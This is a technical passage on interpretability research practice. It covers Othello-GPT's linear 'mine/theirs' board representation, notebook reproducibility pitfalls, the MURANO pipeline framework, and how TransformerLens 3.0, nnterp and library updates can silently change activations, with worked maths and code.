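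Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the activations. A linear probe has three learned vectors for each square, one per class. It takes the dot product of each with the residual vector *x* and picks the class with the highest score:

$$w_{empty}\cdot x,\qquad w_{black}\cdot x,\qquad w_{white}\cdot x$$

Training changes only these vectors, not the model. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model already stores the property along some direction. A non-linear probe adds a small hidden layer, so it can also combine several stored properties into a new one.

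The linear probes got at least 20.4 percent of squares wrong at every layer, while the best non-linear probe got 1.7 percent wrong. On an untrained network, the non-linear probes got at least 25.4 percent wrong, so the low error on the trained network did not come simply from the probes computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues also used gradient descent to change the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions then mostly fitted the edited board.

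This was awkward for interpretability researchers because techniques such as direct logit attribution rely on features being directions in the residual stream. Only then can a feature be split into a sum of contributions from the model's components. Othello-GPT seemed to store its most important feature in some other way. Nanda thought it possible that the model stored simpler features linearly and that the non-linear probe did the last step of the calculation itself.

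### Twenty hours of work

Nanda had never played Othello, so he began by playing against an online program for 30 to 60 minutes. He then loaded the published weights and games and wrote functions to convert between the model's 60 move tokens, the 64 squares and their printed names. He put all 4.5 million games into one tensor, although 10,000 would have been enough, and cached the activations for 100 games so he could look them up without running the model again. Plotting took about four hours, partly because he was debugging animations of whole games, and he thinks he could have managed with much less. He gives no times for the other steps.

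His only definite plan was to take apart one of the original non-linear probes, but that looked laborious, so he tried the quick methods from the previous section instead. Direct logit attribution on a few moves pointed to the MLPs of layers 5 and 6 and the attention part of layer 7. Splitting the attention parts into heads didn't help, and he learned little from the attention patterns. He noticed that some heads attended only to every second move, but didn't recognise this as the first clue to the answer.

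Patching was harder to set up than in the name task, because changing an early move can make later moves illegal. He gave up looking for a principled pair of games and changed only the last of 30 moves, from H0 to G0 (he numbers columns from 0). The change made C0 an illegal next move, so he measured C0's logit. When he patched whole layers, the MLPs of layers 0, 5 and 6 stood out. He again learned nothing from differences in attention patterns. He then compared each neuron's direct contribution to C0's logit in the two runs (a neuron is a single unit in an MLP's hidden layer), and about ten neurons stood out.

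After looking at neurons in general, he returned to patching. The model has about 16,000 neurons, too many to patch one by one, so he tried those whose activations differed most between the runs. When he copied their corrupted values into the clean run, he found that none was necessary. But when he copied clean values into the corrupted run, a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored 75 percent of the effect on C0's logit. He would have missed this neuron if he had run only the first test. The mismatch may be due to dropout, which Li and colleagues used in training. Dropout switches off activations at random and so encourages backup routes.

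To see when the neuron was active, Nanda took the 30 moves with the highest activation out of 3,000 and averaged their boards. Some had black on D1 and white on E2, and others had the reverse. He then multiplied the boards by an alternating sequence of 1 and −1, so that a disc's sign showed whether it belonged to the player about to move. On all 30 boards, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the player's own. If C0 is empty, the player can trap D1 by placing a disc there, so the neuron seemed to detect one way for C0 to be legal.

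His notes begin "Omg idea! Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He was inclined to check more neurons first, but he was late for work, so he started training a probe. He had never trained one before, and he guessed the layer and the optimiser settings and didn't set up controls. To avoid writing code for the new labels, he trained one probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move, and the first long run worked.

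With TransformerLens, failed attempts took Nanda little time. Caching, attribution and patching each took a few lines of code, so he could drop an idea after one plot. But he wrote the library himself and already had experience reading transformer circuits. He warns that beginners may not be able to work this way, and he thinks he was lucky with the project. He later reported much less success with similar attempts. The 20 hours exclude the write-up, which took far longer.

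### Why changing the labels makes the board linear

Two moves show the difference between the labels. With the squares named as in Li and colleagues' paper, Black opens on C5 and captures the white disc on D5. White replies on C6 and takes D5 back.

| Square | After Black's C5 (White to move) | After White's C6 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | black, theirs | black, mine |
| D5 | black, theirs | white, theirs |

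A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move. The disc on C5 stays black but its relative label changes, while the disc on D5 changes colour but keeps its relative label. Suppose the model has a direction for each square, and the residual vector's coordinate along that direction is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". The coordinate for C5 then goes from −1 to +1, even though a black/white probe should output "black" both times.

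Knowing whose turn it is doesn't rescue the linear probe. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let *s* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when the product *sm* is +1. A linear probe can only form a score such as

$$am + bs + c$$

and this score has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The black cases are (*m*, *s*) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding their two scores gives 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their scores also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No choice of *a*, *b* and *c* satisfies both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can combine *m* and *s* correctly, and Nanda suspects that the original non-linear probes did just that.

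The argument also explains the size of the original failure. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53 percent of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 percent of squares, slightly below the 77 to 80 percent that their linear probes scored.

In code, the whole discovery is one line:

```python
import torch
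import torch.nn.functional as F

W = torch.nn.Parameter(0.02 * torch.randn(512, 64, 3))   # width x squares x classes
opt = torch.optim.AdamW([W], lr=1e-4, weight_decay=1e-2, betas=(0.9, 0.99))

# resid: N x 512, detached    board: N x 64, with 0 empty, 1 black, 2 white
for resid, board, black_to_move in batches:
    keep = black_to_move[:, None] | (board == 0)
    labels = torch.where(keep, board, 3 - board)         # 1 mine, 2 theirs
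    scores = torch.einsum("nd,dsc->nsc", resid, W)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(scores.flatten(0, 1), labels.flatten())
    opt.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    opt.step()
```

The line that defines `labels` swaps black and white whenever White is to move. Without it, this is the linear probe that failed.

Nanda also compared his two separate probes as a further check. Nothing in the training forced the two to be related, but each worked fairly well on the other player's moves once he swapped the two colours, except in the corners. Their directions were also almost exact opposites.

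Six months after the post, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg measured the effect properly in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained one relabelled probe per layer and tested each on 1,000 new games.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
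| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

For comparison, guessing the most common state of each square at each move number scores 61.8 percent. Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37 percent for a linear probe on an untrained network. That baseline looks wrong, because always answering "empty" would score higher and Li and colleagues got more than 70 percent from a similar control.

The relabelled probe's layer-by-layer figures probably start one layer later than those of the two black/white probes. Before the first layer, the residual vector holds only the latest move and its place in the game, so no probe should do much better there than the guess. The black/white probes score 62 and 63 percent at that point, but the relabelled probe's first figure is already 90.9 percent. The best accuracies don't depend on where the figures start.

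### Flipping a disc

A probe can read a property that the model never uses. Nanda therefore tried to change the board with the probe's own direction. For one square he took the difference between the "mine" and "theirs" vectors and scaled it to length 1. Call the result *p*. The coordinate of the residual vector along *p* is *x* · *p*, and he reversed its sign after layer 4:

$$x' = x - (1+k)(x\cdot p)\,p$$

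A coordinate of 3 becomes −3 with *k* = 1 and −6 with *k* = 2. The rest of the vector stays the same in both cases.

His first attempt, with *k* = 1, worked fairly well, and the edit raised the scores of moves that were legal only on the edited board. Later attempts needed other values of *k*, one worked only after layer 3, and flipping two discs at once had a weaker effect. The newly legal moves also stayed less likely than ordinary legal moves. In these games a legal move has a log-probability of about −2 (14 percent) and an illegal one about −11 (0.002 percent). His example of a useful but imperfect edit raises a move to −4 (about 2 percent). Nanda calls these case studies the weakest part of the project.

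Nanda and colleagues replaced them with 1,000 test cases. For a board with *N* legal moves, they took the model's *N* highest-ranked moves and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Gradient descent on the non-linear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

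A simple addition does at least as well as the original method. That matters because gradient descent can push activations into states that no game produces, which makes a successful edit hard to interpret. The later team's experiment differs slightly from the notebook's because they edited the residual stream at every layer. They found that the model changes its predictions only if they edit enough layers, and they suggest that later layers otherwise recover the original board from information written earlier.

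### What came out of the mine/theirs directions

With a linear probe, researchers can trace the board back to the components that write it, just as direct logit attribution traces a logit. A square stops being empty once a player moves there, so to track which squares are empty, the first attention layer only has to pass on which moves have occurred. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from filled ones with 76.8 percent accuracy before that layer and 98.9 percent after it. They also found heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, the same alternation Nanda had seen in his early plots.

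The team also found a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting it for one flipped disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board with that disc unflipped. The result was unexpected because a transformer has to work out the board at every position in the sequence in parallel, here in eight layers, and can't update it move by move as a person would.

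The board state only partly explains the model's moves. From about move 30, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the model's internal board state still changes its predictions at this stage, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for the same task.

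Other researchers have since found the board state in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that deeper models generally encode the board more linearly in later layers, and that editing it at certain layers, roughly halfway through the model, affects the next move. A replication on a 6 × 6 board, *othello gpt 0* (2025), reached over 98 percent accuracy with mine/theirs labels in layers 5 and 6. Accuracy was about 5 percent higher for "theirs" than for "mine", probably because the latest disc and everything it captured always belong to the opponent. The follow-up, *othello gpt 1* (2025), took 16 hours over two days and found several more linear features.

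In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features.

How Othello-GPT computes "mine" and "theirs" is less settled. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), an interim report, gives evidence for many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board, but could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. Neuron 1393, with its three squares on one diagonal, looks like a similar local rule, although it concerns legal moves and not the state of a square. That neuron isn't fully explained either. When Nanda plotted its activations over many positions, almost all the positions with high activations had the expected pattern, but so did many with negative activations.

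### What a notebook makes fast, and what it breaks

Nanda wrote his code in a Python file that his editor ran one cell at a time, as a notebook does. A single Python process, the kernel, runs the cells and stays alive between them. The model, the games and the cached activations stay in memory, so testing a new idea takes a few lines of code and perhaps a forward pass. With an ordinary script, he would have had to reload everything for each new plot. Each plot also appears next to the code that made it.

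The kernel also keeps the effects of cells that the user has since edited, deleted or run twice. Suppose `boards` holds 1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, and `sign` alternates between 1 and −1 from move to move. This line turns colours into mine and theirs:

```python
boards *= sign
```

If the user runs the cell a second time, it turns them back. A linear probe trained after that would score about 75 percent, and the user might conclude that the idea had failed. The line `relative = boards * sign` is safe to repeat because it does not change `boards`.

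Running cells out of order causes similar trouble. If a later cell reassigns `p` to another square's direction, rerunning an earlier cell that uses `p` runs the old experiment on the new square.

Hooks left on a model are worse because they don't show up in any variable. The example below uses a two-number residual vector and the flip from the previous section with *k* = 1.

```python
# Cell 1
import torch
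layer = torch.nn.Identity()              # stands in for layer 4
p = torch.tensor([1.0, 0.0])             # "mine" direction for one square
x = torch.tensor([[3.0, 5.0]])

# Cell 2
def flip(module, args, output):
    coord = output @ p
    return output - 2 * coord[:, None] * p

layer.register_forward_hook(flip)
print(layer(x))
```

The first time cell 2 runs, it prints `[[-3., 5.]]`, so the flip works. The second time, it prints `[[3., 5.]]`, as if the edit had no effect, because the first hook is still attached and the second flip undoes the first. A third run would seem to work again. If you correct a mistake in `flip` and rerun the cell, the old version stays attached and runs before the new one. The cell doesn't save the handle needed to remove the hook. A temporary hook, such as one passed to TransformerLens' `run_with_hooks`, avoids these problems.

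Restarting the kernel and running every cell from the top is the standard test for such errors, and many public notebooks fail it. Pimentel and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to run roughly 860,000 of them. About 24 percent finished without an error, and about 4 percent gave the same results as the saved copy. Common causes of failure included missing packages or data files and cells run out of order. The figures are old and cover notebooks of every kind, including coursework. The results in the other 96 percent weren't necessarily wrong, since a plot or a random number can differ harmlessly between runs.

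### MURANO: experiments as pipelines

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a more structured alternative, an open-source framework published in August 2026. The framework represents an experiment as a list of steps, such as loading prompts, recording activations, patching and scoring, and a pipeline runs them in order. The steps share named results through a container called Results, and each step declares which names it reads and writes.

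MURANO uses these declarations to catch some notebook errors early. Before each step, it checks that the required inputs exist and have the declared type. It warns the user if two steps in a pipeline write to the same name, because the second will replace the first. The user can also check the whole pipeline without running it. Interventions are functions that MURANO applies during a forward pass or text generation, so the user doesn't attach hooks by hand.

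MURANO also uses a single format for component addresses. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. One step can select heads and pass their addresses to another step that ablates them, so the user doesn't have to translate between two libraries' naming schemes. Some steps don't accept every form of address, and only the path-patching step currently uses the part that names a query, key or value.

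The protection has gaps. MURANO doesn't check that a step's output has the type the step declared. A pipeline can also start from the Results container of an earlier run, which is convenient in a notebook but carries over old values. The advance check doesn't cover that case because it assumes an empty container.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the framework by repeating published work. On the name task in GPT-2 small, a sweep over all heads found the three name movers and two negative name movers of the original paper. Other results replicated less well. Patching the queries through the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference for two of the name movers, as expected, but raised it slightly for L9H6. Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with their averages changed the logit difference only from 3.48 to 3.52, so this test doesn't show the model needs them. The backup heads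 described in the previous section could explain this, but the team didn't test for them.

The second test repeated a study that had found a direction separating true from false statements in Llama-2-13B. Adding the direction to false statements closed 88 percent of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements, compared with 85 percent in the original study. Subtracting it from true statements closed 98 percent, compared with 97 percent. Probe accuracies matched the original less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons.

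In a third example, the team steered Gemma 2 with a California feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at once. At the highest steering strength, all four test texts broke down into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

The core code was shorter with MURANO in each case. The head sweep took 17 statements in MURANO against 35 in nnsight, the truth direction 10 against 14, and the California feature 13 against 24 with a library for sparse autoencoders. These counts leave out imports and shared set-up. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they don't measure usability or reproducibility, and they didn't time users or count their mistakes. MURANO runs its steps strictly in sequence and supports only certain Hugging Face models. Othello-GPT comes from a different code base, so a user would probably have to convert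 it first.

### When to move code out of the notebook

In Nanda's first two days, each step depended on what he had just seen, so a pipeline would not have helped him much. He couldn't have specified in advance that he would patch neurons, look at one of them and multiply the boards by an alternating sign. Some of his regrets are about preparing too much, such as filtering out unusual games and polishing his plots before he knew what he would need.

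But functions that many cells depend on are worth moving into an imported file early. In this project, those were the code that replays a game and the conversions between three ways of numbering the squares. A mistake in either shifts every later plot, and the tests are short. For example, a test can check that the board has four black discs and one white after Black plays C5, then three of each after White plays C6.

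The experiment is worth moving from the notebook to a script once the researcher wants to make a claim about more than a few examples. For Othello-GPT, the post lists the work that this still required: training one probe on both players' moves, including the first and last five moves of each game, which Nanda had left out, and testing the edits on the original benchmark. Nobody could do that reliably by rerunning notebook cells. A script that starts from the saved weights, fixes its random seeds and writes its results to a file can repeat the test for every layer and setting. It can also run overnight, which matters more for a model that takes minutes to load than for one as small as Othello-GPT.

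## The 2026 rewrite of TransformerLens and the problem of mismatched models

A saved script repeats an experiment only if it loads the same model each time. TransformerLens, which both notebooks above use, changed how it loads models in version 3.0, released in April 2026. GPT-2 gives the same next-token probabilities under the default settings of versions 2 and 3, but many of its activations differ. A probe trained on the old activations can fail on the new ones without any error message.

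### One copy for every model, or the original

Versions 1 and 2 loaded language models into HookedTransformer, a general transformer class that the library's developers had written themselves, with hook points built in. To load Llama, the library renamed and reshaped the published weights and put them into this class. Every model then had the same names and tensor shapes, so code written for GPT-2 also ran on Llama.

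Fitting a new architecture into the common implementation took a lot of work, and any departure from Hugging Face's version could introduce a bug. Larson, who led the release of version 3.0, calls this the biggest problem with the older versions and says that support for new models lagged behind the field. The developers gave much the same reason in *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a Manifund request for money to build the replacement.

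According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0 reduced such departures from the behaviour of Hugging Face's library in a number of models. The notes for version 2.15.1 list a fix to Llama's rotary embeddings, the rotations of queries and keys that encode the distance between tokens. The old loader could also replace a model's settings. In a comment on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a reader posted code that loads the altered GPT-2 into TransformerLens and then manually resets eps, a constant inside each LayerNorm, because the library overwrites it.

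Version 3.0 wraps the Hugging Face model in a class called TransformerBridge. An adapter for each architecture records which Hugging Face module is the attention part, which is the MLP and so on, and the bridge attaches uniformly named hook points to them. By Larson's count, the library supported roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0 and 48 architectures, used by about 9,000 models, at version 3.0. The maintainers are still testing those models.

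The release removed only one function and one parameter that version 2.0 had marked for removal, along with four loading options: `n_devices` (for splitting a model over several graphics cards), `move_to_device`, `first_n_layers` and `n_ctx` (the maximum text length). Later 3.x releases restored `n_devices` and `n_ctx`, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* shows. The loading function can now also load a particular training checkpoint for models with published checkpoints, such as Pythia, and `generate` can return an activation cache for the whole generated text. HookedTransformer still works throughout version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

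In the new design, Hugging Face's code controls the loop over layers, so the bridge can't start a forward pass at a middle layer from a stored residual vector. It raises an error if the user passes `start_at_layer`.

### How the old loader changed the weights

HookedTransformer changed a model's weights by default, whereas TransformerBridge makes the same changes only when the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`. TransformerLens' *Further Comments* derives these changes, none of which affects the predicted probabilities apart from rounding.

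The first change is the folding of LayerNorm's learned multiplier *g* and offset *b* into the next layer. Let *x* be a residual vector *r* after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided by the root mean square of what remains. If the next layer has weights *W* and offset *c*, and vectors are rows, as in the library's code, then

$$(g*x+b)W+c = x\,(\mathrm{diag}(g)W) + (bW+c)$$

Here diag(*g*)*W* is *W* with each row multiplied by the matching number in *g*. Both brackets on the right contain only fixed parameters, so the loader can compute them once and use them as the new weights and offset.

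Suppose the residual stream is two numbers, *r* = (5, 1). Subtracting the mean, 3, gives (2, −2), and dividing by the standard deviation, 2, gives *x* = (1, −1). Let *g* = (2, 3), *b* = (1, 0) and *c* = 5, and let the next layer have a single output with weights 4 and 1.

- Original weights: LayerNorm puts out (2 × 1 + 1, 3 × −1 + 0) = (3, −3), and the next layer computes 3 × 4 − 3 × 1 + 5 = 14.
- Folded weights: the new weights are 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 1 = 3, and the new offset is 1 × 4 + 0 × 1 + 5 = 9. The next layer computes 1 × 8 − 1 × 3 + 9 = 14.

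The loader also subtracts the folded weights' average from each weight, which turns 8 and 3 into 2.5 and −2.5. The output is still 2.5 + 2.5 + 9 = 14 because *x* always has a mean of zero.

The second change centres the weights that write to the residual stream. The loader adjusts the embeddings and the output weights of every attention part and MLP so that each vector they add has a mean of zero. The residual vector then has a mean of zero too, so (5, 1) becomes (2, −2). Every component still receives *x* = (1, −1), because it reads the stream through a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway.

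This argument fails for Llama, Qwen and most other recent models because they use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean first. RMSNorm turns (5, 1) into about (1.39, 0.28) but turns the centred version, (2, −2), into (1, −1), so centring would change what the model computes. Folding *g* still works, but according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module, users should switch off both bias folding and the centring of the folded weights when a model uses RMSNorm.

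The third change centres the unembedding matrix, so that the logits at each position average zero over the vocabulary. This subtracts the same number *a* from every logit, and *a* cancels when the model turns logits into probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{z_k-a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j-a}} = \frac{e^{-a}e^{z_k}}{e^{-a}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, and the first token has a probability of 88 percent in both cases. Differences between logits also stay the same, including the logit difference from the name task.

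The last change moves the value biases, constant vectors that attention heads add to their values, into the attention layer's output bias. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its weighted average of the values always includes the whole bias, whichever tokens it attends to. The loader multiplies each head's value bias by $W_O$, adds the results to the output bias, and sets the value biases to zero.

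### Why a probe can fail when the predictions agree

The table shows where a hook would notice each change in a LayerNorm model.

| Change | Activations that differ | Quantities that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold LayerNorm | the vector after LayerNorm | residual stream |
| Centre writing weights | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | the vector after LayerNorm |
| Centre unembedding | logits | probabilities, logit differences |
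| Fold value biases | each head's values and their mixture | output of the whole attention part |

Suppose a probe reads the residual stream and answers "yes" when *w* · *r* is above 4, with *w* = (1, 0). With the original weights, the vector (5, 1) scores 5, so the answer is "yes". With centred weights, the same text gives (2, −2), which scores 2, so the answer is "no". If *m* is the mean of *r*, the score after centring is

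$$w\cdot r' = w\cdot r - m\sum_i w_i$$

Moving the threshold doesn't fix the probe, because *m* differs between tokens. Subtracting the mean of *w* from each of its entries converts a probe trained on centred activations exactly for use on the original ones. A probe trained on the original activations can't generally be converted for use on centred ones, because they no longer contain *m*. If the probe relied on *m*, it needs retraining. The same applies to any other tool trained on stored activations, such as a sparse autoencoder.

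A fixed steering vector added to the residual stream of a LayerNorm model has the same effect with original or centred weights, since the next LayerNorm removes any difference in the mean. But its strength can differ if the researcher rescales the vector to a standard length. Suppose the steering direction is (5, 1) with the original weights and (2, −2) with centred ones, and both are scaled to length 1. After LayerNorm subtracts the mean, the original vector has a length of only 0.55, while the centred vector still has a length of 1. Before LayerNorm's division, the centred vector is therefore 1.8 times as strong at the same nominal strength.

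Steering the vector after LayerNorm is riskier. In the folding example, adding (1, 0) there raises the next layer's output by 4 with the original weights and by 8 with the folded ones. To get the same effect after folding, the researcher has to divide the steering vector by *g*. This applies to RMSNorm models too, although a probe on their residual stream should carry over because folding doesn't change the stream.

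Ablation results can also differ. On the original weights, a hook that sets a head's mixed values to zero removes the head's value bias too. After folding, the same hook leaves the bias in place, because the bias now belongs to the attention layer as a whole. Patching between two runs is safe as long as both use the same weight settings.

A researcher who returns to a version 2 project can call `enable_compatibility_mode` to restore the old processing. The library version, the weight settings and the activations for one short text are worth saving in the same file as any new probe or steering vector. Comparing those activations after the next upgrade takes a single forward pass and will reveal a change that comparing predictions would miss.

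### Errors in the input

Two people can load identical weights and still feed the model different tokens for the same text. TransformerLens adds a start-of-text token by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. GPT-2's own tokenizer doesn't add one. A position copied from one set-up to the other is therefore off by one, and the activations also differ because every later token can attend to the extra one.

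The difference can arise within a single notebook because the bridge's `generate` function accepts the `prepend_bos` option but ignores it and follows the tokenizer's default. With GPT-2, the same string can therefore be given a start token in `run_with_cache` but not in `generate`.

The right default also depends on the model. Version 2.9.0 switched the token off for the Bloom family. The commit notes in the project's code repository, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, describe a worse case with Qwen, whose tokenizer has no start token. The library used the marker that ends a conversational turn instead, and Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter vision model, generated nothing until the developers changed the default. Printing the tokens as strings, as in the first notebook, reveals all of these errors.

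Chat models need more than a start token. Their training texts have markers around each message and another where the model's reply begins. A prompt without them often still produces fluent text, but the model may continue the question instead of answering it, or stop at once. Its activations then come from a kind of input it rarely meets in use. The tokenizer usually carries the right format, so the user can print the formatted prompt before running anything:

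```python
text = tok.apply_chat_template(messages, tokenize=False,
                               add_generation_prompt=True)
ids = tok(text, add_special_tokens=False, return_tensors="pt").input_ids
print(tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(ids[0]))
```

The template often includes the start token already, and `add_special_tokens=False` prevents a second one. Passing `ids` instead of `text` to the library prevents a duplicate there too. Generating about twenty tokens and reading them also helps.

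A comparison with the original model can't detect an error in the input format, because both implementations receive the same wrong input. TransformerLens' developers ran into this problem with M2M100, a translation model that needs a token naming the target language. Their test left that token out, and the model scored 38.6 out of 100 for text quality, even though its output matched Hugging Face's token for token. The model translated correctly once the language token was added.

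### Rounding errors and changed return types

Large models usually run in 2-byte formats, where rounding can look like a bug. One such format, bfloat16, stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so if the top two logits are 18.09 and 18.15, both become 18.125 and tie. Two correct implementations can also round differently because they add the same numbers in different orders.

The repository records such a case with a tiny, randomly initialised version of Bamba, a model that combines attention with another type of layer. The bridge and Hugging Face's generation function produced different final tokens. The developers found that the bridge exactly matched the model it wrapped. Hugging Face's results differed by 0.019 at the attention layer depending on whether the model reused stored values from earlier tokens, and the two highest-scoring candidates for the final token were only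 0.0027 apart.

A quick test is to repeat the comparison on a short text in float32, the 4-byte format. Differences caused by rounding shrink greatly, while those caused by a mistake in the code stay about the same size. If the model is too large to run in float32, the gap between its two highest logits at least shows whether a small numerical difference could have changed the answer.

Updates to Hugging Face's library cause another kind of error. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that from version 4.54 of the transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen return a tensor instead of a tuple that contains one. He says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. This steering hook shows how that can happen:

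```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    output[0].add_(vector)
```

If `output` is a tuple, `output[0]` is the full tensor of texts × tokens × width, and the hook steers every text in the batch. If `output` is a tensor, `output[0]` is only the first text. The addition still runs because the shapes are compatible, but in a batch of 32 the other 31 texts are unchanged, and the average effect drops to about a thirty-second of its true size. With a single text the hook behaves correctly in both versions, so testing on one prompt won't reveal the bug.

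The remedy is to unpack the output explicitly and check its shape:

```python
hidden = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
assert hidden.shape == (batch, tokens, width)
```

Another good test is to run the hook on two copies of the same text, which should both change equally. Code that replaces a layer can have the opposite problem, still returning a tuple when the surrounding model expects a tensor. sbhavani (2026), in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, fixed this in an Nvidia example with a custom Llama layer. The mismatch had made the example stop with a failure, so it was easier to notice.

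### Two ways to validate a model

nnterp, the library that Dumas describes, offers uniform names with less machinery than TransformerBridge. It is a thin layer over nnsight, which runs the Hugging Face model directly. A table for each architecture maps the original module names to standard ones, such as `layers` and `self_attn`. The user can then read or set `model.layers_output[5]` without knowing whether the layer returns a tuple or a tensor. The original names still work, and a user can supply a new table for a custom model.

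When nnterp loads a model, it runs four kinds of test:

- the outputs of modules have the expected shapes;
- attention weights add up to 1, if the user has asked for access to them;
- an intervention changes the model's output;
- skipping layers preserves causality, though the paper doesn't explain how it tests this.

Dumas reports that the tests caught the change in transformers 4.54 on the day it appeared. They are most useful for catching mistakes of that kind, where the library reads from the wrong place. He describes them as sanity checks and warns that subtle errors may remain, especially in access to attention weights. To get those weights, nnterp reads an intermediate variable by name from Hugging Face's code, and a new release can rename that variable. Accessing the weights also requires a slower implementation of attention.

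The paper gives little other evidence. Dumas counts more than 50 model variants in 16 families in the abstract, but 21 families in the validation section. The appendix lists 26 model classes, with attention weights still unfinished for four of them. Dumas reports no speed or memory measurements for nnterp itself and relies on those published for nnsight.

TransformerBridge's developers run a much larger suite, mostly before they list a model as verified and not each time a user loads it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes its standard phases:

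| Phase | Comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 | bridge against the Hugging Face model, original weights |
| 2 | bridge against HookedTransformer, original weights |
| 3 | bridge against HookedTransformer, processed weights |
| 4 | quality of generated text, as scored by GPT-2 Medium |

Phases 2 and 3 convert the models to float32 before comparing them, so that rounding doesn't hide a real difference. Phase 1 is the most important test for new users, and phase 3 matters to anyone reproducing results from version 2. The text score is harder to interpret, as M2M100 shows, and it applies only to English.

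nnterp has less need for a numerical comparison because it doesn't recompute anything. TransformerBridge often does. To provide hooks on queries, keys and attention patterns, it repeats parts of the attention calculation in its own code, and there the old problem of imperfect copies returns. While adding Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the developers found that the bridge's logits differed from Hugging Face's by up to 13.6, because the bridge rotated the wrong pairs of numbers in the queries and keys. In Microsoft's BitNet, a missing normalisation step caused errors of hundreds of logits. Comparison with the original exposed both errors, and the developers fixed them.

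Another bug, which affected more than one architecture, left the bridge's wrappers in training mode. Dropout therefore stayed active in the recomputed attention of models whose settings included it, and the same text could give different results on each run. The developers noticed only when they added a model whose small test version had dropout switched on. For some architectures, including Llama 4, they now leave attention entirely to Hugging Face's code, which avoids such errors.

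Even a correct hook can mislead, because the same hook name can refer to different quantities in different models. In Marian, a translation model, the embedding hook stores vectors before the model multiplies them by the square root of their width, which is a factor of 32 at a width of 1,024. In M2M100, the hook with the same name stores them after the multiplication. `hook_attn_in` usually reads the residual stream before normalisation, but it reads a different quantity in OLMo 2. A script that compares these activations across models will run without errors and report a difference between hook points as a difference between models.

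The documentation can be ambiguous too. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention output alone. For GPT-2, you can find out which is correct by adding the hook's value to the layer's input and MLP output. If the hook stores only the attention output, the sum must equal the layer's final output.

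The smaller interface of nnterp is probably the better choice for probing and steering the residual stream of many models, because it puts less code between the user and the original model. A circuit analysis like the one in the name task needs queries, keys and separate heads. The nnterp paper lists access to queries, keys and values as future work, so TransformerBridge suits such an analysis better, provided someone has checked the model being studied.

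A model can be listed as "supported" without having been fully checked against the Hugging Face version. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* shows that an adapter can be exempted from individual phases of the test suite or from all of it. The developers also test many adapters on tiny models with random weights. For Qwen3.5-MoE, the tiny version matched Hugging Face exactly, but the 35-billion-parameter models had not been verified when the developers added the adapter, because testing them needs larger hardware. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists each model's status and the date of its last check.

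Users can make the most important comparisons themselves in a few lines:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
hf = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).float().eval()
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name, device="cpu")
ids = bridge.to_tokens(["The capital of France is",
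                        "The capital of Italy is"])

def gap(a, b):
    return (a - b).abs().max().item()

with torch.no_grad():
    original = hf(ids).logits
    first, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids)
    second = bridge(ids)
    print("against Hugging Face:", gap(first, original))
    print("between two runs:", gap(first, second))

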